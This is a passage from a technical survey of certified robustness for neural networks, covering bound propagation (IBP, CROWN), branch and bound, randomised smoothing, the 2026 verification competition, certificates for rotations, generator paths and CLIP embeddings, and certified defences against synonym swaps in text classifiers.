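The original input is $(0,0)$, with a score of 3.5, and the adversary may change each input by up to 1. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between $-2$ and $2$, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. IBP concludes that $s\ge3.5-2-2=-0.5$, and a negative bound certifies nothing. The true minimum is 1.5. The first neuron reaches 2 only if $x_2=1$ and the second only if $x_2=-1$, but IBP allows both at once because its intervals don't track how each neuron depends on the inputs.

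CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps that record by using linear functions as limits. If a ReLU's input $t$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, then

$$\alpha t\ \le\ \max(0,t)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the lower line, a common rule sets $\alpha=1$ when $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and $\alpha=0$ when it is smaller, which leaves less area between the lines. A neuron that stays on or off throughout the range is linear there and needs no approximation. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards through the network until it has a linear lower bound on the score in terms of the inputs. The dual norm then gives the minimum of this bound over the ball, as for a linear classifier.

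In the example, the upper lines are $(x_1+x_2+2)/2$ and $(x_1-x_2+2)/2$. Their sum is $x_1+2$, because $x_2$ cancels, so

$$s\ \ge\ 3.5-(x_1+2)\ =\ 1.5-x_1\ \ge\ 0.5.$$

CROWN therefore certifies the input that IBP could not. The bound is still 1 below the true minimum because the upper lines lie above the ReLUs.

These errors accumulate with depth. Every neuron that could be either on or off adds slack, which widens the ranges in the next layer. Wider ranges leave more neurons in this state and put the lines further from the ReLUs. Training can counteract this, as when Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have good IBP bounds, which favours weights for which even a crude method like IBP works well.

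### Why attention is harder

An ordinary layer multiplies changing inputs by fixed weights. The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, also multiply changing numbers by each other. They compute a query and a key from each word's vector, and the products of queries and keys determine how much each word influences the others.

The graph of a product $qk$ is a saddle, which no plane fits well. If $q$ and $k$ both range from $-1$ to $1$, one valid upper bound is $q-k+1$. It is exact along two edges of the square, but at $q=1,\ k=-1$ it equals 3 while the product is $-1$, an error of 4. The mirror-image bound $k-q+1$ has the same error at the opposite corner. Averaging the two bounds gives the constant 1, which reduces the largest error to 2.

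Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use this freedom. An earlier verifier used the same one of the two planes every time. Their method blends the two in a different proportion for each product and tunes the proportions with the optimisers used to train networks. Every blend is a valid bound, so stopping the tuning early never makes the certificate false. They tested sentiment classifiers against changes to one word's embedding. The new radii were about the same as the old ones for one-layer models, but up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models.

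Attention also passes its scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that when each score has its own interval, the worst weighted average occurs with every score at one end of its interval. Twenty scores have about a million such combinations, but after sorting, the number that need checking grows only in proportion to the number of scores. The resulting bound is the tightest that intervals alone can give, so any improvement has to use the links among the scores, or between the scores and the values they weight.

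### Splitting the problem into cases

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. This is branch and bound. Lower the constant in the two-neuron example from 3.5 to 2.5. CROWN's bound falls to $-0.5$, although the true minimum is 0.5. Now treat each on/off combination as its own case:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Lowest value for inputs between $-1$ and $1$ |
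|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2.5-2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| On | Off | $2.5-x_1-x_2$ | 0.5 |
| Off | On | $2.5-x_1+x_2$ | 0.5 |
| Off | Off | $2.5$ | 2.5 |

The bound is positive in every case, so the certificate holds. In a larger network, the program discards each case whose bound is positive and splits the others again. For a ReLU network this eventually settles the question, apart from rounding error, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive. Thirty undecided neurons can produce about a billion cases, so the method is practical only if good bounds eliminate most of them early. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges instead is often better.

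The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it tunes the slopes of CROWN's lower lines, feeds each on/off decision back into the bounds, and adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neurons. It runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

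### Adding noise and counting votes

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input number and define a new classifier that returns the class the network picks most often. If the network picks class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and every other class with probability at most $p_B<p_A$, the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the Euclidean radius

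$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

A standard normal variable falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ with probability $p$. Replacing $p_B$ with its largest possible value, $1-p_A$, simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

For the proof, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around $x$. Changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the cloud by $\delta$. In the worst case, the network answers $A$ on a region that contains a share $p_A$ of the original cloud but as little as possible of the shifted one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, shows that this region has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the shift, the probability of $A$ is

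$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

which exceeds one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier, and the certified radius is the distance from $x$ to its boundary.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then count the votes for that class among fresh copies, typically 100,000. From this count they compute a lower bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true $p_A$. If the bound is not above one half, the classifier abstains.

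Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and 99,200 of the 100,000 copies receive the same class. The lower limit on $p_A$ is about 0.9911, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9911)\approx 2.37$, so the certified radius is about 1.18. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same class, the certified radius would be only 1.91, because a finite sample cannot show that $p_A$ is exactly 1. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is 1.23. More noise permits larger radii but makes the image harder to recognise.

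The method needs only the network's answers, so it works for architectures that bound propagation can't handle. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy for Euclidean changes below 0.5. By 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with an image-generation model before classifying. The guarantee is much weaker if the adversary may change every pixel, because a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on an image with 150,528 values covers a change of only about 0.0013 to each value, a third of one brightness step. For text, researchers replace Gaussian noise with randomly masked or deleted words.

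### How far the proofs reach in 2026

The 2026 verification competition ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. Participation had grown from 8 teams the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

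Soundness remains a practical concern. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Some of these answers didn't affect soundness. For example, one developer blamed a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples. But for most problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

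The competition also included image classifiers from recent certified training, which the table compares with networks that have small Lipschitz constants. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such networks to billions of parameters and reports better results on nearly every measure than the earlier ones it lists, so the best scores of those earlier networks serve as lower limits for this type of network.

| Images | Allowed change | Approach | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy |
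|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | IBP-based training, then branch and bound | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | IBP-based training, then branch and bound | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per pixel value | IBP-based training, then branch and bound | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 36/255 | Small Lipschitz constant | Above 73.3% | Above 64.8% |
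| TinyImageNet | Euclidean length 36/255 | Small Lipschitz constant | Above 41.2% | Above 29.0% |

The different kinds of change are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 111/255, three times the limit in the fourth row. At 8/255, the competition's network scores below the 40.06% that Li and colleagues had listed by August 2022, so progress on this benchmark has been slow.

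Verification can also run out of time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks on six such networks undecided. A wider CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 60.28% at 2/255, with another 14.33% of the images undecided, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%.

Verification is much further behind for transformers. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN verified only 123 of 200 cases for changes of 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The designers had removed the easiest cases and those for which an attack succeeded. Another tool, ACT, returned "verified" for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers because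 it excludes most known counterexamples.

Network size alone does not explain the difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on an image network with 138 million parameters, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The text models that Liu and colleagues tested, including the four-layer TinyBERT, have at most six layers, and the threat model is a ball around the embedding of one word.

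*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the next word-piece predicted by the full GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, stays the same under small changes to its input vectors. At a radius of 0.002, it reports success for 40% of 50 samples. The method relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 eliminated every unsound result in 450 checks but reduced the success rate from 54% to 40%. The results are useful evidence of stability, but like CLEVER's, they depend on the tests having found the worst cases.

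Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model because the bounds often become too loose to be informative as they pass through the layers. They instead verify individual layers, mainly of GPT-2, to bound how much simpler, more interpretable networks can differ from the parts they replace. They build each layer's input set from sampled embeddings and do not prove that it contains every output the previous layer can produce. Joining the layers into one proof would require larger input sets, about five times larger at GPT-2's sixth layer.

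## What can be certified when an image is rotated, restyled or otherwise changed in content?

The certificates described so far cover norm balls, which can leave out changes that preserve a picture's content or include changes that alter it. Researchers have exploited both faults in classifiers whose certificates were valid.

### Natural-looking changes outside the ball, new digits inside it

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed an attack that makes large but smooth changes to a photograph. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in overall colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue, so the changes are mostly soft shading. To attack a smoothed classifier, they optimised each change over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would assign a wide majority of the copies to the same wrong class.

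The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. On CIFAR-10 with noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the wrong answers had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the unaltered images. On ImageNet the attack produced larger radii than the originals only at the lowest noise level, though it used only ten target classes. It also worked against networks trained for bound propagation. At a radius of 8/255, nine small networks had an average certified accuracy of about 28% on ordinary images, while about 33% of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong class.

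All of these certificates are true. Each covers the ball around the altered image, and the original lies outside that ball. But an attacker can fool any system that takes a large certified radius as a sign that the label is right.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched inside the norm ball for changes that turn one digit into another. They used a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. An automated method found the training image of a different class that was closest after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

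For 88% of the handmade images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit, compared with 37% of the automated images. The certified classifier mostly kept its original label, as the proof implied. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated images, but its label matched the people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade images. Robust training seems to increase this disagreement. On the automated images that did change the human label, an undefended network matched the people's label 51% of the time, while five networks built for robustness matched it 8% to 27% of the time.

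A smaller ball would exclude some of these images, but it would also exclude more harmless changes. Another option is to change the distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. With such a distance, a classifier could label every input correctly by storing one example per class and picking the nearest. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original classification task.

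### Ranges of angle and brightness

Another option is to define the set by the operation that produces the change. If $T(x,\theta)$ is the image after an operation with parameter $\theta$, such as a rotation by $\theta$ degrees, the threat model is

$$S(x)=\{T(x,\theta):\theta\in\Theta\}$$

for a chosen range $\Theta$. A rotation can move an image a long way in every norm, but the adversary chooses only one number.

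Brightness changes are easier to handle than rotations. Adding $b$ to every pixel moves the image along a straight line, so a verifier can treat $b$ as the network's only input. To fill in a pixel of a rotated image, a program finds where that point came from in the original, usually between pixels, and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it. This bilinear interpolation makes each pixel's value a curved function of the angle. If the verifier were given a separate range for each pixel, it would also have to consider images in which one pixel has turned by 5° and its neighbour by 25°.

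DeepG, the system described in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019), ties each pixel to the angle by bounding it above and below with linear functions of the angle. In the paper's example, a pixel has values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at five random angles $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians. The best line below all five points is $1.07-0.9\theta$, but the pixel's value dips under that line at some unsampled angles. DeepG divides the range of angles into pieces and bounds the dip in each piece, using its value at the midpoint and a limit on its slope. It keeps splitting the worst piece until the bound is tight enough. Here the dip is at most 0.10, so lowering the line by that amount gives $0.97-0.9\theta$, a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

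Unlike CLEVER, DeepG can rule out surprises between its random samples, because it has only one angle, or a handful of parameters, to search.

DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified digit images for rotations of up to 30° either way, compared with 7.1% using a separate range for each pixel. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, it certified 77.0%, compared with none using separate ranges. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a successor for aerospace uses that tightens the linear bounds and runs on graphics processors.

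*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to the transformation's parameter. For brightness, the classifier labels copies of the image with random brightness shifts instead of pixel noise. These shifts add up, so an adversary's shift of $b$ followed by a random shift of $\varepsilon$ is the same as one shift of $b+\varepsilon$. The argument for Gaussian pixel noise therefore also applies here, and the majority answer is constant for all $|b|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

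Rotations don't add up exactly. Turning an image by 15° twice means interpolating twice, and the result differs slightly from a single turn of 30°. For rotations, TSS goes back to adding Gaussian noise to the pixels and covers the curve of rotated images with Euclidean balls. It rotates the image to angles $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$, checks that the smoothed answer is the same at each, and computes the certified radii. If $R$ is the smallest radius, the whole range of angles is safe when

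$$M=\max_{\alpha\in\Theta}\ \min_i\ \|T(x,\alpha)-T(x,\alpha_i)\|_2\ <\ R.$$

The interpolation error $M$ is the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. TSS bounds it by rotating the image to many more angles in each gap between sampled angles, then using a Lipschitz constant to cover the remaining angles. The network doesn't process these extra images, so computing the bound takes little time. On CIFAR-10, with 556 main angles and 200 finer ones per gap, it took less than two seconds per image.

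The table shows results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network's accuracy was 74.4% without an attack.

| Allowed change | Certified accuracy, TSS | Accuracy under attack, TSS | Accuracy under attack, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

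For brightness, the certificate is nearly tight and the defended network is far better than the ordinary one. For scaling, the ordinary network did better under attack than the smoothed one. A stronger attack might lower the ordinary network's 49.8% accuracy, but scaling has only one parameter to search, so the attack is unlikely to have missed a worse case. I wouldn't call smoothing a gain in robustness to scaling, because it gives the user a proof but lowers accuracy.

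These sets also contain only the exact outputs of one formula, whereas a photograph from a tilted camera differs in other small ways. TSS can certify against a Euclidean perturbation of up to 0.05 combined with a rotation of up to 30° and a brightness change of up to 20%, with a certified accuracy of 26.6% on ImageNet. That perturbation is a tenth of the radius of 0.5 in the earlier smoothing results. TSS also blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, because a rotation would otherwise bring in pixels from beyond the frame.

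### Paths through a generator

A generative model can supply a formula for changes that otherwise have none, such as turning a head or closing a pair of eyes. It maps points in a latent space (a space of relatively short vectors) to images, so moving a point changes the image's content.

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent points and join them with a straight line. Decoding the points on the line gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles. They aim to prove that a classifier for an attribute such as baldness gives the same answer for every picture decoded from the line.

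Standard bound propagation fails here because it works with convex sets, and any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is two overlaid faces. Mirman and colleagues instead track the line itself through the network. A ReLU network turns a straight line into a chain of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. Tracking every piece is exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so their method, ApproxLine, replaces clusters of short pieces with boxes. This loses some precision but keeps the proof sound, and ApproxLine scaled to networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

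The method can also bound the share of the path on which the classifier is right. In a small example, one box covers 60% of the path and lies entirely on the correct side of the boundary, while the remaining piece crosses it. The classifier is therefore right on at least 60% of the path.

Moving along a straight line in an ordinary generator's latent space may change several things at once, such as hairstyle and head angle. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, therefore impose two requirements on the generator. Different kinds of change must correspond to perpendicular directions, so that one can vary without the others, and each change must be continuous, so that all its images lie on one segment. Their system, GCERT, can then pass that segment to existing verifiers, including complete ones, for changes such as rain, artistic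 style or opening and closing eyes.

Both guarantees cover only the images that the generator produces, and neither proof limits how much these differ from real ones. If the generator draws rain badly, the certificate may not hold for photographs of real rain. Even the starting point of the path is usually the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, which may differ from the original.

### Rotating an embedding between two prompts

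Generators also need training images that show the change. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by describing the change in words. They use CLIP, an OpenAI model whose image and text encoders both produce vectors of length one in the same space. CLIP classifies a photograph with embedding $z$ by picking the class $c$ with the largest $z\cdot u_c$, where $u_c$ is the embedding of a prompt for that class, such as "a photo of a gyoza". This is a linear readout whose weights are the prompt embeddings.

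Two further prompts specify the change, for instance one for a gyoza (a Japanese dumpling) and one for a triangular gyoza. Their embeddings span a plane. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length one in that plane, with $e_1$ pointing along the first prompt. The image embedding splits into a part of length $r$ inside the plane and a part $z_\perp$ perpendicular to it. The method rotates the first part and leaves the second alone:

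$$\gamma(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\;e_1+\sin\varphi\;e_2)+z_\perp.$$

The path starts at the image's own angle and ends at the angle of the second prompt or, in another version, the angle of a reference image that shows the change. Yang and colleagues rescale this range of angles to an extent between 0 and 1.

Along the path, the gap between classes $c$ and $j$ is

$$m_{c,j}(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

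where $A=r\,e_1\cdot(u_c-u_j)$, $B=r\,e_2\cdot(u_c-u_j)$ and $C=z_\perp\cdot(u_c-u_j)$. This is a sinusoid with amplitude $\sqrt{A^2+B^2}$ plus a constant, so school trigonometry gives its zeros. If $|C|$ exceeds the amplitude, there are none. With the invented values $A=0.03$, $B=-0.04$ and $C=0.01$, the gap starts at 0.04 for $\varphi=0$ and reaches zero at about 48.4°. On a path from 0° to 60°, that is an extent of 0.81.

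The predicted class can change only at one of these zeros. Sorting the zeros for all pairs of classes divides the path into intervals, and checking one point in each interval gives the class throughout that interval. Apart from rounding, the result is sound and complete for the path, and the image encoder needs to run only once.

For one photograph of gyoza, the prediction stays "gyoza" until extent 0.77 on the path towards "triangular", then becomes "samosa". On the path towards "soft", it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63, and on the path towards "on a plate" it never changes. It is debatable whether the change to "samosa" is a mistake. A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, but the dataset images closest to the end of that path are samosas, so the rotation may have changed the food as well as its shape.

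To test whether the paths follow visible changes, Yang and colleagues assembled image sequences in which an attribute changes gradually. They fitted an arc through the embeddings of each sequence and measured the share of the arc on which the original prediction held. For sequences of real photographs, the table gives the average difference between this share and the corresponding share of the certified path. The baseline, ExactLine, certifies a straight pixel-by-pixel blend of two images.

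| Images and attribute | ExactLine | Path set by text | Path set by a reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Flowers, shape | 23.5% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Textures, colour | 29.9% | 21.3% | 19.3% |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

The new paths usually match better, but the text version did worse than the baseline on aircraft backgrounds and in two other comparisons. Several other entries are exactly zero, which may only mean that the prediction never changed on either path. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because CLIP similarity helped order the real photographs.

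The certificate proves that the prediction is constant along one curve in embedding space, not for all photographs of triangular gyoza. A real photograph with a new shape would probably also differ in lighting, angle and background, which changes the part $z_\perp$ that the method holds fixed. There may be no image whose embedding lies on the curve. Shapes drawn around sentence embeddings have the same problem, but DeepG and TSS don't, since every angle in their range produces an actual image and their proofs include the whole network.

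Yang and colleagues partly address this with a misalignment budget $\delta$, which widens the curve into a tube. The prediction is constant for every embedding within $\delta$ of $\gamma(\varphi)$ if the predicted class $c$ satisfies

$$\frac{m_{c,j}(\varphi)}{\|u_c-u_j\|_2}>\delta\quad\text{for every rival } j.$$

The left-hand side is the distance to a flat boundary from the linear case. In tests with random embeddings inside the tube, predictions almost always held where the certificate applied, as the theorem requires. But the user has to choose $\delta$, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how large it must be for the tube to contain the embeddings of real photographs. They warn against treating the results as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use. Checking whether a new photograph's embedding falls inside the tube is easy, but anyone who has the photograph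 can simply classify it.

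## What can be guaranteed when words are swapped for listed synonyms?

A list of synonyms exactly defines the allowed changes to a text, just as a range of angles defines the allowed rotations of an image. For a text of $n$ words, let $L_i$ be the list of words allowed at position $i$, including the original word. The threat model contains every text formed by choosing one word from each list, so it has $|L_1|\times|L_2|\times\dots\times|L_n|$ members. The number of words and their order stay the same.

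### The worst word at each position

A linear bag-of-words classifier ignores word order. It gives each word $w$ a fixed score $v(w)$ and adds these up, together with an offset $b$. Each position contributes to the total independently, so the adversary's best strategy is to pick the lowest-scoring word at every position:

$$\min_{x'\in S(x)} s(x') = b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{w\in L_i} v(w).$$

Take the short film review "great acting, slow plot", with $b=0$ and a positive score meaning a positive review.

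| Original word | Allowed words and their scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| great | great 2.0, good 1.2, fine 0.5 | 0.5 |
| acting | acting 0.1, performance 0.0 | 0.0 |
| slow | slow −0.8, sluggish −1.1 | −1.1 |
| plot | plot 0 | 0 |

The original review scores 1.3. The lists allow $3\times2\times2\times1=12$ variants, and the worst of them, "fine performance, sluggish plot", scores $-0.6$, so the review cannot be certified. If we remove "fine" from the first list, the worst of the eight remaining variants scores $1.2+0-1.1=0.1$, so the review is certified against all of them.

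This method is sound, complete, and fast. For the earlier 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word, it looks up 180 scores instead of checking every variant. If the adversary may swap at most $k$ words, we subtract only the $k$ largest drops from the original score. Here $k=1$ is enough to change the answer, because "fine acting, slow plot" scores $-0.2$.

The mistake may be in the synonym list rather than the classifier. Many readers would take "fine performance, sluggish plot" as a negative review. If it is one, the classifier's new answer is correct and "fine" should not have been on the list.

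### A box around each word's substitutes

In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so we can't find the worst word at each position separately. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) put a box around the vectors of the allowed words at each position. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among those vectors to the largest. Interval bound propagation (IBP) then passes the boxes through the network to compute a lower bound on the margin. The boxes cover every allowed combination of words, but they also contain many points that don't correspond to any word, which can make the bound loose.

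Their lists contain up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in a "counter-fitted" embedding, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. At test time, a language model removes substitutes that make the text much less probable. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the median review has $10^{31}$ variants.

Jia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (CNN), which reads a text through short windows of words, to have good IBP bounds. Its certified accuracy was 74.2% and its accuracy under attack was 75.0%, so the bounds left little uncertainty. With ordinary training, the same type of network had a certified accuracy of 0.1% and an accuracy under attack of 7.9%. Adding random variants of each review to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2%, but certified accuracy only to 0.3%. Certified training reduced accuracy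 on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the shape of the boxes. Jia and colleagues pass each word vector through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so training can rearrange the vectors to fit a box more closely. Without this layer, no network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also targets the embedding, with a training loss designed to tighten its intervals.

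Giving all synonyms the same vector would be simpler and would stop swaps from changing the classifier's output. However, it would also merge words with very different meanings, because a word's synonyms have other synonyms, which would all need the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### A simplex for a few swaps

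If the adversary may change only a few words, the boxes are larger than necessary because they allow every word to change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplex, which generalises the triangle to more dimensions. Let $z$ be the original text's word vectors joined end to end, and let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be the corresponding vectors for all texts that differ from it by one swap. For up to $k$ swaps, the corners of the simplex are $z$ and the points $z+k(p_m-z)$.

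To see why this shape contains every allowed text, take $k$ swaps at different positions. Their effects on the joined vector add up, so the result is

$$z+\sum_{m}(p_m-z)=\frac1k\sum_{m}\big[z+k(p_m-z)\big],$$

where the sums run over the chosen swaps. The right-hand side is an average of $k$ corners, so it lies inside the simplex. With fewer swaps, $z$ takes the place of the missing corners. The method passes each corner through the first layer, takes the range of the results, and continues with ordinary IBP.

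Huang and colleagues compared this with adversarial training, in which an attack called HotFlip searches for a damaging variant of each training example and the network trains on that variant. (Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out because the search was too slow for their setting.) The networks were shallow CNNs that classified short film-review sentences by sentiment and news items by topic. The threat models allowed few enough variants to check them all, which gives the exact robust accuracy.

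| Task and allowed change | Training | Plain accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, up to 3 synonym swaps | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 synonym swaps | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 typos | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 typos | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
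| News, up to 2 typos | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| News, up to 2 typos | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The most striking result, the drop from 74.9% to 25.8%, is for typos, not synonyms. A sentence had up to 1.4 million typo variants but at most 5,136 synonym variants, so HotFlip was much more likely to miss a damaging typo. For synonyms, IBP training raised exact robust accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and lowered plain accuracy by 3.3 points. Its main advantage is that certifying a sentence takes the equivalent of two runs of the network, however many variants there are.

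### Getting past the depth of BERT

These networks have only a few layers, and IBP's errors accumulate with depth. BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on, has 12 layers in its standard version, each with attention. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried IBP on BERT in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the bounds became too loose to give a usable result. BERT also splits words into pieces, whereas the IBP methods assume one vector per word.

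Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoid both problems with randomised smoothing. Instead of adding Gaussian noise, their method makes each copy by replacing every word at random with a member of a larger set of related words. Suppose an adversary swaps a word for a listed synonym. If the two words have nearly the same set of random replacements, the swap hardly changes the distribution of copies. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of replacements that word $i$ has in common with any of its synonyms. However many words the adversary swaps, the probability of any class changes by at most

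$$q=1-\prod_i q_i.$$

The certificate therefore holds if the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than $2q$. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 99% for each, $q$ is about 0.096, so a lead of 20 percentage points is enough. With an overlap of 90%, $q$ is about 0.65 and no lead is large enough.

To make replacement sets overlap heavily, Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms and keep up to 100 of the closest words they reach. If a chain contains at most 100 words, all of them share one replacement set, so swapping one for another does not weaken the guarantee. But chains also connect unrelated words, which makes the random copies harder to classify. With a CNN on IMDB, increasing the limit from 20 to 100 words raised certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16%, while plain accuracy hardly changed. At 1,000 words, plain accuracy fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy to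 65.13%.

Zhao and colleagues combine the two approaches in a system called CISS. A shallow CNN first turns the text into an embedding, and IBP bounds how far any listed swaps can move it. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to this embedding and passes the noisy copies through a small decoder to BERT. Let $\hat R$ be the IBP bound on the Euclidean distance moved. The certificate holds if

$$\hat R\ \le\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

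where the right-hand side is the usual smoothing radius. BERT can be as deep as one likes, because IBP never has to pass through it. Training adjusts the encoder to keep $\hat R$ below the radius. With $\sigma=1$ and 30,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.5, so the encoder must keep all variants of a text within that distance.

CISS reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp, a collection of customer reviews. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Under an attack that used the same synonym lists, CISS's accuracy was less than two percentage points above its certified accuracy on both datasets, while an ordinary BERT's accuracy fell to 5.68% on IMDB and 50.09% on Yelp.

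Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different synonym lists. Ye and colleagues list every word above a fixed similarity threshold, while Zhao and colleagues use the lists from Jia and colleagues without the language-model filter. The table shows certified accuracy on IMDB.

| Method | Lists of Ye and colleagues | Lists of Jia and colleagues, unfiltered |
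|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 79.74% | 68.60% |
| SAFER with BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% |
| CISS with BERT | Not tested | 76.45% |

SAFER's lead over IBP shrinks from almost eight points to less than one. The two papers trained their models separately, so the synonym lists may not explain the whole difference, but a certified accuracy means little unless the reader knows which list was used.

### Growth bounds

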